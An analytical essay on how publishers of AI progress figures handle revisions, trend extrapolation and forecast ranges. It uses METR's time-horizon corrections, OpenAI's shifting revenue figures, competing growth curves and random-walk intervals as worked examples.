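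Even a real pattern in past revisions might not repeat. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours in February 2026, and the January regression would have predicted an upward revision to about 29 hours. METR's next revision reduced it to 12. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the January regression describes a change of tasks and the later revision fixed a mistake, but a publisher can't know in advance what will cause the next revision.

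The seven revisions have a standard deviation of 0.65 doublings, so METR would need about 80 independent revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 0.2 doublings.

To get around the shortage, the IMF suggests that a statistical office launching a new quarterly series should first simulate the early estimates it would have published in past years and compare them with the final data. Epoch AI could do this for its index by recalculating each model's value from only the scores that existed a month after release. With hundreds of models, it would quickly learn how much first values usually move and in which direction. METR could do less with this method because it tests each model on the whole suite at once.

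### METR's March 2026 correction

METR's fit is supposed to choose the horizon and the slope β that make a model's results most likely. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code maximized something slightly different:

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

The log-likelihood measures how well a curve matches the results. The second term penalizes steep curves, so the fitted curve was shallower than the data supported. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

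A shallower curve raises the horizon of a strong model and lowers that of a weak one. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its results mainly fix the upper part of its curve. Suppose they fix its success rate at 80% on three-hour tasks. The curve then falls to 50% at 12 hours if the slope is 1, and at 14 hours if the slope is 0.9.

A weak model fails most of the suite, so its results mainly determine the lower part of its success curve. If they put its success rate at 20% on 12-minute tasks, its estimated horizon is 3 minutes with a slope of 1 and 2.6 minutes with a slope of 0.9. Estimates for models in the middle of the range change little with the slope, because those models have results on both sides of their horizon.

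The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine had reported Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 hours to nearly 98. The corrected value was 11 hours 59 minutes, which is 17% lower and equivalent to losing a little over a month of progress. The 80% horizons generally rose, and for earlier models they changed more than the 50% horizons did.

The error matters even though the new value is well inside the old interval. The interval describes chance in the choice of tasks, but the penalty raised the values for every strong model at the same time, so it exaggerated both the record and the gap between strong and weak models.

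This error was significant under the policy above because it changed the leading model's headline value by more than 10%. METR should therefore have corrected it at once for every model and told readers its cause and size. METR did most of this. It recalculated all its estimates and announced the correction in a thread on X, which is linked from its *Progress Report* (2026). Its later note on modelling assumptions gives the formula, explains the direction of the error and plots the old and new values for all models.

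METR also considered whether its process needed changing, as Eurostat asks when an error is systemic. Barry wrote in the note that finding one clear mistake naturally raises concerns about others, then went through the remaining assumptions and published how much each affected the results, which few publishers of AI benchmarks do.

The weak point is the change log, where most users would look first. The METR entry for 3 March reads in full: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." A reader who had saved the February figure for Opus 4.6 could not tell from this whether it had gone up or down. The fuller note came more than two weeks later. Under the policy, the entry might have looked like this:

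> **3 March 2026, error correction.** A penalty in our curve fit made slopes too shallow, so we recalculated every model's horizons from the same test results. Recent models' 50% horizons fall by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's falls from 14.5 to 12.0 hours. Earlier models change less. Most 80% horizons rise. The February data file is still available.

The size of a revision matters most to people who copy the numbers. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR's analysis, and journalists had already quoted the 14.5-hour figure. When Eurostat corrects a headline figure, it writes to everyone who received the original and marks the new release "revised". METR can't know everyone who copied its chart, but it could write to the few organizations that republish its data.

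Barry's common-slope curve predicted unseen tasks better than METR's and put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours. Under the policy, METR was right to keep its method for the time being, because the separate slopes are a defensible choice that it had documented, and replacing them would be a major revision. Switching immediately to whichever curve currently looks best would make the series jump every few months. It is better to show the alternative alongside the headline figure and switch at the next planned release if the alternative still predicts better.

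### OpenAI's annualized revenue

Deployment figures have the same problems, with more money at stake. In the autumn of 2026, three figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue circulated within a few weeks. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, often by multiplying one month's figure by 12.

| Period | Annualized revenue | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $40 billion | Includes money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April |
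| September, as reported on 29 September | Almost $70 billion | Probably sales through cloud partners at full value |
| End of September, as reported on 8 October | Almost $50 billion | Only OpenAI's own share of certain partner sales |

Mills (2026, *Scoop*) reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, but did not mention a change in what the figure counted. Nine days later, Mills (2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*) explained that the figure came from an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue for comparison with Anthropic's. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and counts the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

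Investors treated the $50 billion figure as bad news, although OpenAI's business had not shrunk. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the fall in share prices. The restatement lowered the figure by 29%, or 0.49 doublings, which is about the same size as METR's mean absolute revision.

Who produced the $70 billion figure is still disputed. Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* reports that OpenAI itself indicated nearly $70 billion to investors at a separate event. Dina (2026) collects the other accounts in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. A source told CNN that the figure did not come from OpenAI, and The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said annualized revenue had grown 70% in the quarter.

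The accounting explanation works only if the calculation added sales that OpenAI doesn't count at all, probably including some of Microsoft's. According to Reuters, Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. If OpenAI's partners kept the same share and OpenAI already counted the rest, adding back their cut would yield $20 billion only if partner sales were $125 billion, far more than OpenAI's total revenue.

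The growth figure is another check. If revenue rose 70% in the quarter to reach $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion and would have passed $38 billion by mid-August, close to the $40 billion reported. If it rose 70% to reach $70 billion, it would have been about $54 billion in mid-August. The $70 billion may come from applying the 70% to the August figure, which gives $68 billion, but this is a guess, as nobody has published the calculation.

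OpenAI is a private company whose figures reach the public through leaks, so it has no published series to revise. People who chart AI revenue do have a series, and the change in what the figure includes is a break in it. They should keep the $70 billion out of the main line or mark it as a different measure. The August and October figures are closer to being comparable, although the August figure includes the old Microsoft money.

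Adjusting Anthropic's figure is the easier way to compare the two companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI-style accounting would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. That would leave roughly $59 billion to $61 billion of its $65 billion, still well above OpenAI's $50 billion, even though Anthropic had passed $65 billion by July and OpenAI's figure is for September.

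Leaving the wrong number in a chart would also distort the growth it shows afterward. According to Dina, Bloomberg reported on 9 October that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. If it does, a chart with $70 billion already entered for September will show no growth in a quarter when revenue rose by 40%.

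## Deciding whether a trend can be extended

People usually extend the trend on METR's chart by fitting a curve to the points and continuing it past the last one. A good fit is weak evidence about the future, because very different curves can pass equally close to the same points.

### Four curves through the same points

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with an item-response model, letting ability follow four curves over time. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon doubles at a fixed interval, which Moss estimates at 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). On the quadratic curve, growth keeps speeding up. Growth on the power-law curve can speed up or slow down, and the S-shaped saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

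| Ability over time | Average date of a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Average date of a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss scored each curve by using it to predict individual results from all the others. The best and worst scores differed by about six points, too little to choose between the curves. Such scores mostly measure how well a curve fills gaps between known points. Beyond the last point, the straight line and the quadratic curve reach a one-month horizon ten months apart and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart.

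A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favor the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted the curves to all the data, and their scores moved closer together, to within about three points. The older AI models put a kink in the series that no single smooth curve fits well. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite on a specific date. The estimate of that date barely moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contain almost no information about it.

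The dates also depend on whether a month means a working month, about 167 hours, or a calendar month, about 730. Moss's straight-line dates match METR's measurements only with the calendar month. Counting back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling gives a horizon of about 3 hours for November 2025, when METR's best model had about 5. With a working month it would give 42 minutes. Using the working month as the threshold would bring the date forward by about nine months, nearly as much as switching from the straight line to the quadratic curve.

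An error in the level of the series also shifts the forecast date. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculates an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. The two figures differ by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, using the lower figure delays the forecast of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. The lower figure is doubtful. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's, and suggested that Moss's model had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty.

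### The case for an S-curve

The saturating curve has defenders. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data support a slowdown at least as well as continued doubling. They fitted one S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models:

horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−(a × date + b)))

An S-curve grows fastest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. The frontier horizon was then a little under two hours, so their curve implies a ceiling of just under four hours.

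They also fitted a model with two components, base ability and reasoning:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

The idea is that gains from making models larger levelled off, and that training models to reason then started a new wave of gains, which will level off in turn. With an S-curve for each component, the inflection points fall on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The typical error in this table is the square root of their mean squared error:

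| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The S-curve scores better than METR's exponential largely because the loss is squared error in minutes, which depends almost entirely on the strongest models. Missing GPT-5's 138-minute horizon by 20% adds about 760 to the sum of squares, while missing GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon by 50% adds about 7. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where a 50% miss counts for more than a 20% miss at any level. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, that their curves have more parameters, and that they scored every curve on the same points used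 to fit it.

They also prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly after each inflection, and finally flattens. A series of separate technologies can therefore look like one smooth exponential for a while. However, the growth rate of each S-curve falls from the start, so the growth rate of their product also falls, and the product can't reproduce the faster growth in METR's series since 2024. The fitted two-component model can, because the "1 +" in its formula means reasoning adds almost nothing until its term becomes large.

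METR gives a more general objection on its chart's home page. The left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so if the data cover only that side, tiny differences between points can produce wildly different ceilings. This table compares an exponential with two S-curves that start out the same:

| Exponential | S-curve with a 20-hour ceiling | S-curve with a 100-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
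| 1 hour | 0.95 hours | 0.99 hours |
| 5 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 20 hours | 10 hours | 17 hours |
| 80 hours | 16 hours | 44 hours |

When the exponential reaches 5 hours, the three curves differ by at most 20%, which is less than the possible error in METR's measurements, since those can be wrong by a factor of two. When it reaches 80 hours, the curves differ by a factor of five. The objection applies strongly to the reasoning component, because its S-curve depends on at most seven models and has an inflection point more than six months after the last of them.

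Later measurements have contradicted both S-curve fits. The paper's data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours on the same task suite, above the single curve's ceiling, although the interval began below two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on version 1.1 of the suite. The new tasks account for part of the increase, but they raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives only about 6 hours. The 95% interval for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, entirely above this adjusted ceiling.

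The two-component model lasted a little longer. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, when METR's seven-month trend implies a horizon of roughly 6 hours. In the model, reasoning is by then just over halfway to its ceiling and base ability is near its ceiling, so the horizon could only slightly more than double, to perhaps 15 hours. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues estimated recent models' horizons at about a working week, though it measured them on longer tasks.

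Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they asked others to compare the curves again as data arrived. The failure of their fits shows how little anyone could infer from the data of early 2026 about where a ceiling would be, but it does not rule out a higher one.

### How the window changes the doubling time

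Forecasters who agree on steady doubling still have to choose where the fit begins. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three windows. The last column shows what each would have predicted for November 2026, starting from the 5.3 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025:

| Window | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
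| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

A working week is 40 hours, so the trend from the middle window came closest. Some of that is luck, because the starting value could be wrong by a factor of two and the new measurement uses different tasks. But the trend since 2019 was too slow by a factor of two.

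Windows can also be calendar years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, which makes growth in 2025 about 50% faster than the historical rate.

Extending a trend from a very short window is risky. After METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days for the previous six months. At that pace, the frontier time horizon would have doubled six times in nine months, from 12 hours to almost 770 by November, nearly 20 times what METR then measured. The calculation also used METR's February figures, in which the regularization mistake had inflated the estimates for recent models.

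A short window picks up a change of pace quickly but measures the slope imprecisely. If models arrive at a steady rate, the error in the fitted slope is inversely proportional to the window's length raised to the power 1.5, so a window a quarter as long gives an error eight times as large. Choosing the window after seeing the results also adds bias, because people tend to choose the one that supports what they already believe. A publisher can avoid this by fixing two or three windows in advance and always reporting all of them.

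### The change of pace around 2024

METR's trend estimates differ between time windows partly because the slope of the series changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four series for such changes: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from maths tests, and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date.

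Unlike Moss, Epoch AI scored the curves on later data. It fitted each curve to the points up to some date and measured the curve's prediction error over the next six months. Then it added one more point to the fitting data and repeated the process. It also dropped single points or blocks of data to see how easily the best-scoring curve changed.

Three of the four series had sped up compared with a straight line from 2023 onward. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best across them. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any single series, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

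This is better evidence than a search for the best-fitting date, because the split is based on a known difference between models, not on their scores. Ho and colleagues' method, which searches for a date, put the break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model in METR's series to use this kind of reasoning. Either the search was off by a few months, or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

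Reasoning models probably raised the pace. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and computers can check the answers to many programming and maths problems. Developers also let these models use much more computing power when they answer. Epoch AI can't separate the two effects because both changes arrived within a few months of each other.

WeirdML, the exception, fits this explanation. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that setting. Progress there followed a single straight line. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up in it.

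The three series that sped up are not independent. The maths index uses FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which are also used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the same few companies made most of the models in all three. All three series also concentrate on programming and maths, so their agreement does not show that progress also sped up on work that is harder to check.

A change in who leads can also bend a series when no company has sped up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Suppose one company starts at $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts at $1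 billion and grows 10-fold:

| Year | First company | Second company | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $1 billion | – |
| 1 | $35 billion | $10 billion | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | $123 billion | $100 billion | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | $429 billion | $1,000 billion | 6.4-fold |

A record line on a capability chart can also speed up when a faster-improving developer overtakes the leader, even if both have improved at a steady pace. Plotting each developer separately shows whether this has happened. The total in the example can't keep speeding up indefinitely, because its growth rate never exceeds that of the faster company.

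### Evidence from causes

Several curves fit the past, so forecasters have to use evidence from outside the series to choose between them. Computing power has been the steadiest input. The amount used to train leading models has historically grown about 3-fold to 4-fold a year, and time horizons grew at about the same rate before 2024.

The faster pace since then could be temporary. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computing power for reinforcement learning and 99 for the rest of training, and increases the first tenfold a year. After two years, reinforcement learning uses 100 units, about half the total. From then on it can't grow much faster than total computing power, so gains that depend on its rapid growth should slow.

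This argument predicts a slowdown but not when it will happen, and the opposite argument, for faster progress, got its timing wrong. ryan_greenblatt had seen a reasonable case that large increases in reinforcement learning would bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours that month, and models reached 8 hours six months later. The November 2026 update showed no sign of a slowdown, with the frontier horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly 10-fold a year.

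Epoch's index gives a similar rate. Its frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If one doubling on METR's current suite corresponds to about four points, that is 3.5 doublings a year, or one every 104 days, compared with METR's new figure of about 110 days. The two rates are not fully independent evidence, because the conversion comes from models that appear in both series.

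AI now also helps to produce its own progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Both periods are mostly after reasoning models arrived, so this would be a further speedup beyond the one in 2024.

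The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analysis choices, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

The choice of models also affects whether the speedup looks like a step or a change of slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that reading hard to maintain. A single jump raises a forecast by a fixed amount, while a steeper slope raises it more with every month. Outsiders can't check which is right because they don't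 have the internal scores.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check part of the causal claim.

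Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help from AI the doubled pace would require. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If software accounted for half of past progress, it has to advance three times as fast to double the overall pace, assuming computing power grows as before. If it accounted for two thirds, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for other causes, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

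Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power does not speed up, the work has to speed up by the square of the speedup in software progress, so making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires the work to go 4 to 9 times faster. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is consistent with the estimate but subjective.

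On this reasoning, AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to maintain the doubled pace, because the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate while ideas get harder to find. Even a straight line at the new pace is therefore not a cautious forecast. If AI's help grows faster than that, progress will speed up again, and Cotra says the simplest extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones.

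This feedback is the best reason to take Moss's accelerating curves seriously, although time horizons alone aren't enough to distinguish them from steady doubling. Because the feedback comes from one company and concerns well-specified tasks, it justifies adding an accelerating forecast while keeping the steady one.

### Conditions for extending a trend

A publisher can check five conditions before continuing a line. METR's time horizon in December 2026 meets some of them better than others:

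| Condition | How to check it | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The points are comparable | Fit the trend within one method, or re-measure older models | Doubtful across the move to longer tasks |
| The test is not near its ceiling | Check that the best models still fail many of the hardest tasks | Failed on version 1.1 above 16 hours, better on the longer tasks |
| The causes are stable, or the forecast models their changes | List what drove past growth and ask whether each will continue | Failed for a single line since 2019, uncertain since late 2025 |
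| Independent series agree | Compare with tests that share few tasks and models | Partly met, with WeirdML as an exception |
| The forecast is short compared with the record | Test the curve on past data at the same distance | Met for about six months |

A trend can be reliably extended only while the test has room above current scores, and that room tends to run out sooner than publishers expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. As a test saturates, percentage scores flatten, while time horizons can jump. METR found that the horizon of the model nearest the end of the task suite was the most sensitive to the choice of curve, yet most people start their forecasts from that model.

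When the causes of a trend are changing, the publisher can draw a line for each explanation and state what would have to be true for it to hold. For METR's series, the lines could show a return to the pre-2024 pace, steady doubling at the recent pace, and further acceleration from AI research. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring several imperfect signals and building systems that can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends. A publisher could decide in advance, for example, to refit the trend if two successive frontier models are more than one doubling above or below the line.

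Epoch AI's test suggests a practical limit on how far a trend can be extended. It used six months as its main test distance, for series that covered at most about four years, because longer tests would have left too little data. Passing such a test justifies some trust in a curve six months ahead and much less beyond that. Forecasts based on METR's three windows diverge quickly. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, doubling times of 196 and 89 days give 76 and 166 hours by May 2027, a gap of about 2.2 times. By November 2028 they give about 530 and almost 12,000 hours, a gap of 22 times.

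## Calculating a forecast range from few points

METR's charts shade a band around the trend line, and readers who extend the line tend to extend the band with it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR calculated the band with the same bootstrap it used for the intervals of single models, so the band shows how much the line depends on the choice of tasks. The uncertainty about next year's time horizon is much larger.

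In January 2026 METR gave a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time of AI time horizons since 2019 on its first task suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. Growth from that point at any rate in the interval would put the frontier at 2.9 to 4.5 hours a year later. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

An interval like this does not account for some years bringing more progress than others. It is also based on the assumptions that the average growth of a few years is the underlying rate and that this rate will not change. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites several studies in which ranges calculated from the scatter of past points around a fitted line turned out too narrow.

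### Progress as a random walk

On a fitted line, a good year is a temporary departure. If horizons jump above the line this year, the forecast for next year is still on the line. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead, in which every gain or loss stays in the level:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

Here y is the base-2 logarithm of the indicator, so one unit is one doubling. The drift μ is the average growth per year, and the shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation K. This random walk suits AI better than a straight-line trend does, because developers keep using a good training method after the year they discover it.

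With m yearly changes (so m + 1 yearly values), a forecaster estimates μ as the average change and K as the standard deviation of the changes. The forecast for τ years ahead is the last value plus τ times the estimated drift. Its error has two parts. The shocks of the coming τ years add up to a variance of K²τ. The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Together:

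error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is itself an estimate from the same few changes, and may be too small by luck. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond use the Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution:

95% range = forecast ± t × K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose a series grew by 1.2, 1.7 and 2.2 doublings in three successive years and now stands at 1 hour. The drift is 1.7 doublings a year, or one every seven months, and the noise K is 0.5. The forecast for two years ahead is 3.4 doublings higher, or 10.6 hours. The standard error is 0.5 × √(2 + 4/3) = 0.91 doublings, and t for two degrees of freedom is 4.30. The range therefore extends 3.9 doublings either way, a factor of 15, from 42 minutes to 160 hours.

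The table shows how each source of error widens this two-year range. Each figure is a factor above or below the forecast, calculated with noise of 0.5 doublings a year.

| Yearly changes | Future shocks only | Plus uncertain growth rate | Plus uncertain noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

With three changes, most of the width comes from not knowing how noisy the series is. Half-yearly values would reduce that uncertainty by turning the same three years into six changes, which cuts the factor from 15 to about 5. More frequent measurement within those years can't bring it below 3.5, because the growth rate still comes from only three years of history. Very frequent values also consist largely of measurement error, which the formula would treat as lasting shocks.

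### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past year, they estimated the drift and noise from the five most recent changes, then forecast the cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

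The squared errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a good year tends to follow a good year. They let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next, which replaces τ + τ²/m with

[−2θ + (1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Setting θ to 0.63 for every technology matched the forecast errors at nearly all distances. That value was chosen to fit the errors, but a single number would not necessarily have fitted twenty distances at once. In the example with ten changes, the correction widens the range from a factor of 3.4 to about 4.3. The correction is approximate and works poorly for very short series.

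The test probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether it was improving, so they left out some whose progress had stalled. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. The data also cover only costs or prices, not what a technology can do.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also noisier. They fitted this relationship in two ways. For something that doubles every seven months, one fit implies noise of about 0.8 doublings a year and the other about 1.3. Both are extrapolations, because even the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, took about ten months to halve in cost.

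AI's own record seems less noisy, but it is very short. ryan_greenblatt's doubling times for the long run, 2024 and 2025 convert to 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first is an average over several years, which hides the variation between them. Each rate is also higher than the one before, which looks more like a change of trend than random shocks.

### A backtest from February 2025

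A backtest makes a forecast from past data and compares it with what happened next. With a seven-month doubling time, a 56-minute time horizon in February 2025 grows to about 3 hours a year later. Opus 4.6's time horizon was 3.9 times that forecast, a difference of almost two doublings. METR's series covered six years in February 2025, so the random-walk ranges below use m = 6.

| How the range was calculated | Range for February 2026 | Contains 12 hours? |
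|---|---|---|
| Interval for the doubling time only | 2.9 to 4.5 hours | No |
| Random walk, noise 0.5 | 1.2 to 8 hours | No |
| Random walk, noise 0.8 | 40 minutes to 14 hours | Yes |
| Random walk, noise 1.3 | 15 minutes to 37 hours | Yes |

Noise had to be at least 0.7 doublings a year for the range to include 12 hours. A forecaster with only three yearly changes and noise of 0.5 would also have included 12 hours, but only because the range is so wide with so little data, running from about half an hour to 17 hours.

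This result depends on which measurement counts as the outcome and on when the backtest ends. METR's first figure for Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, is just outside the third range, while its estimate from private tasks alone, 7 hours 11 minutes, is inside the second. Nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours on the same task suite. The forecast for that date was 2.3 hours, but with noise of 0.5 the range reached 5.2 hours, so a backtest that stopped in November 2025 would have passed.

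The random walk also starts from the last value, so any luck in that value carries into the forecast. This is a particular problem for a record line, where the latest record-holder's score is usually too high. Starting from the average score of several recent flagship models reduces the error, but the forecast then reacts later to a real jump.

### Forecasts from very short records

METR ran into the problem of a short record before it published anything. A researcher there described a very early version of the chart that used only models released within six months of each other and did not yet include METR's shortest tasks. Extending the trend by twelve months gave a 95% range from 30 minutes to 2 years. If those are working years of 2,000 hours, the top of the range is 8,000 times the bottom.

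With few points, measurement error alone can make a forecast range very wide. Suppose a forecaster has two readings six months apart, each with METR's usual error of a factor of two (a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings). Extending a line through them to a year after the second reading multiplies the second reading's error by three and the first's by two. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 2²) × 0.51 = 1.84 doublings, so the 95% range is a factor of 12 either way, before accounting for future shocks.

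METR lengthened the record by writing 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. Models from before 2023 could pass some of these and so be given a horizon, which extended the series from about two years to six. One critic later reran the forecast without the short tasks, and the forecast date for a one-month horizon moved to mid-2039. With the short tasks restored, using only private tasks changed the date by about half a year.

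A forecast that draws on other benchmarks can be just as fragile. In February 2026 a forecaster on an online forum tried to predict METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. They added four benchmarks to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, refitted the scale, and related it to the time horizons of eight models from 2025. The first fit put Opus 4.6 far ahead, mostly because of its very high score on one test, ARC-AGI-2.

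Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding that one model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro look harder. In the new fit, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with a time horizon of 11 hours, and GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. METR later measured Gemini at 6.4 hours and Opus at 12, putting Opus ahead. The forecaster had expected Gemini to fall short of the fit, as its predecessor had by 18.5%.

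A range calculated from either fit would not have reflected this instability, because each fit treats its own benchmark difficulties as known. A forecaster can detect it by leaving out one model at a time and repeating the whole calculation. If the forecast moves by more than the width of its range, the range is too narrow.

### Averaging several growth shapes

The random-walk formula allows for an uncertain growth rate but assumes that the true rate stays constant. Farmer and Lafond did not model trend changes, although their test errors include the effect of those that occurred. Their forecasts improved as they used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes they could test. But for METR's horizons, the longest window gave the seven-month doubling time that proved too slow.

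When several growth shapes are plausible, a forecaster can calculate a range for each and then combine them:

1. Give each shape a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw many simulated future values from each shape's forecast distribution, in proportion to its weight.
3. Put all the draws together and take the middle 95%.

In March 2025 METR's founding paper already noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Suppose a forecaster had therefore given half the weight to a seven-month doubling time and half to a four-month one, with noise of 0.5 and six yearly changes for both:

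| Forecast for February 2026 | Median | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling | 3.1 hours | 1.2 to 8 hours |
| Four-month doubling | 7.5 hours | 2.9 to 20 hours |
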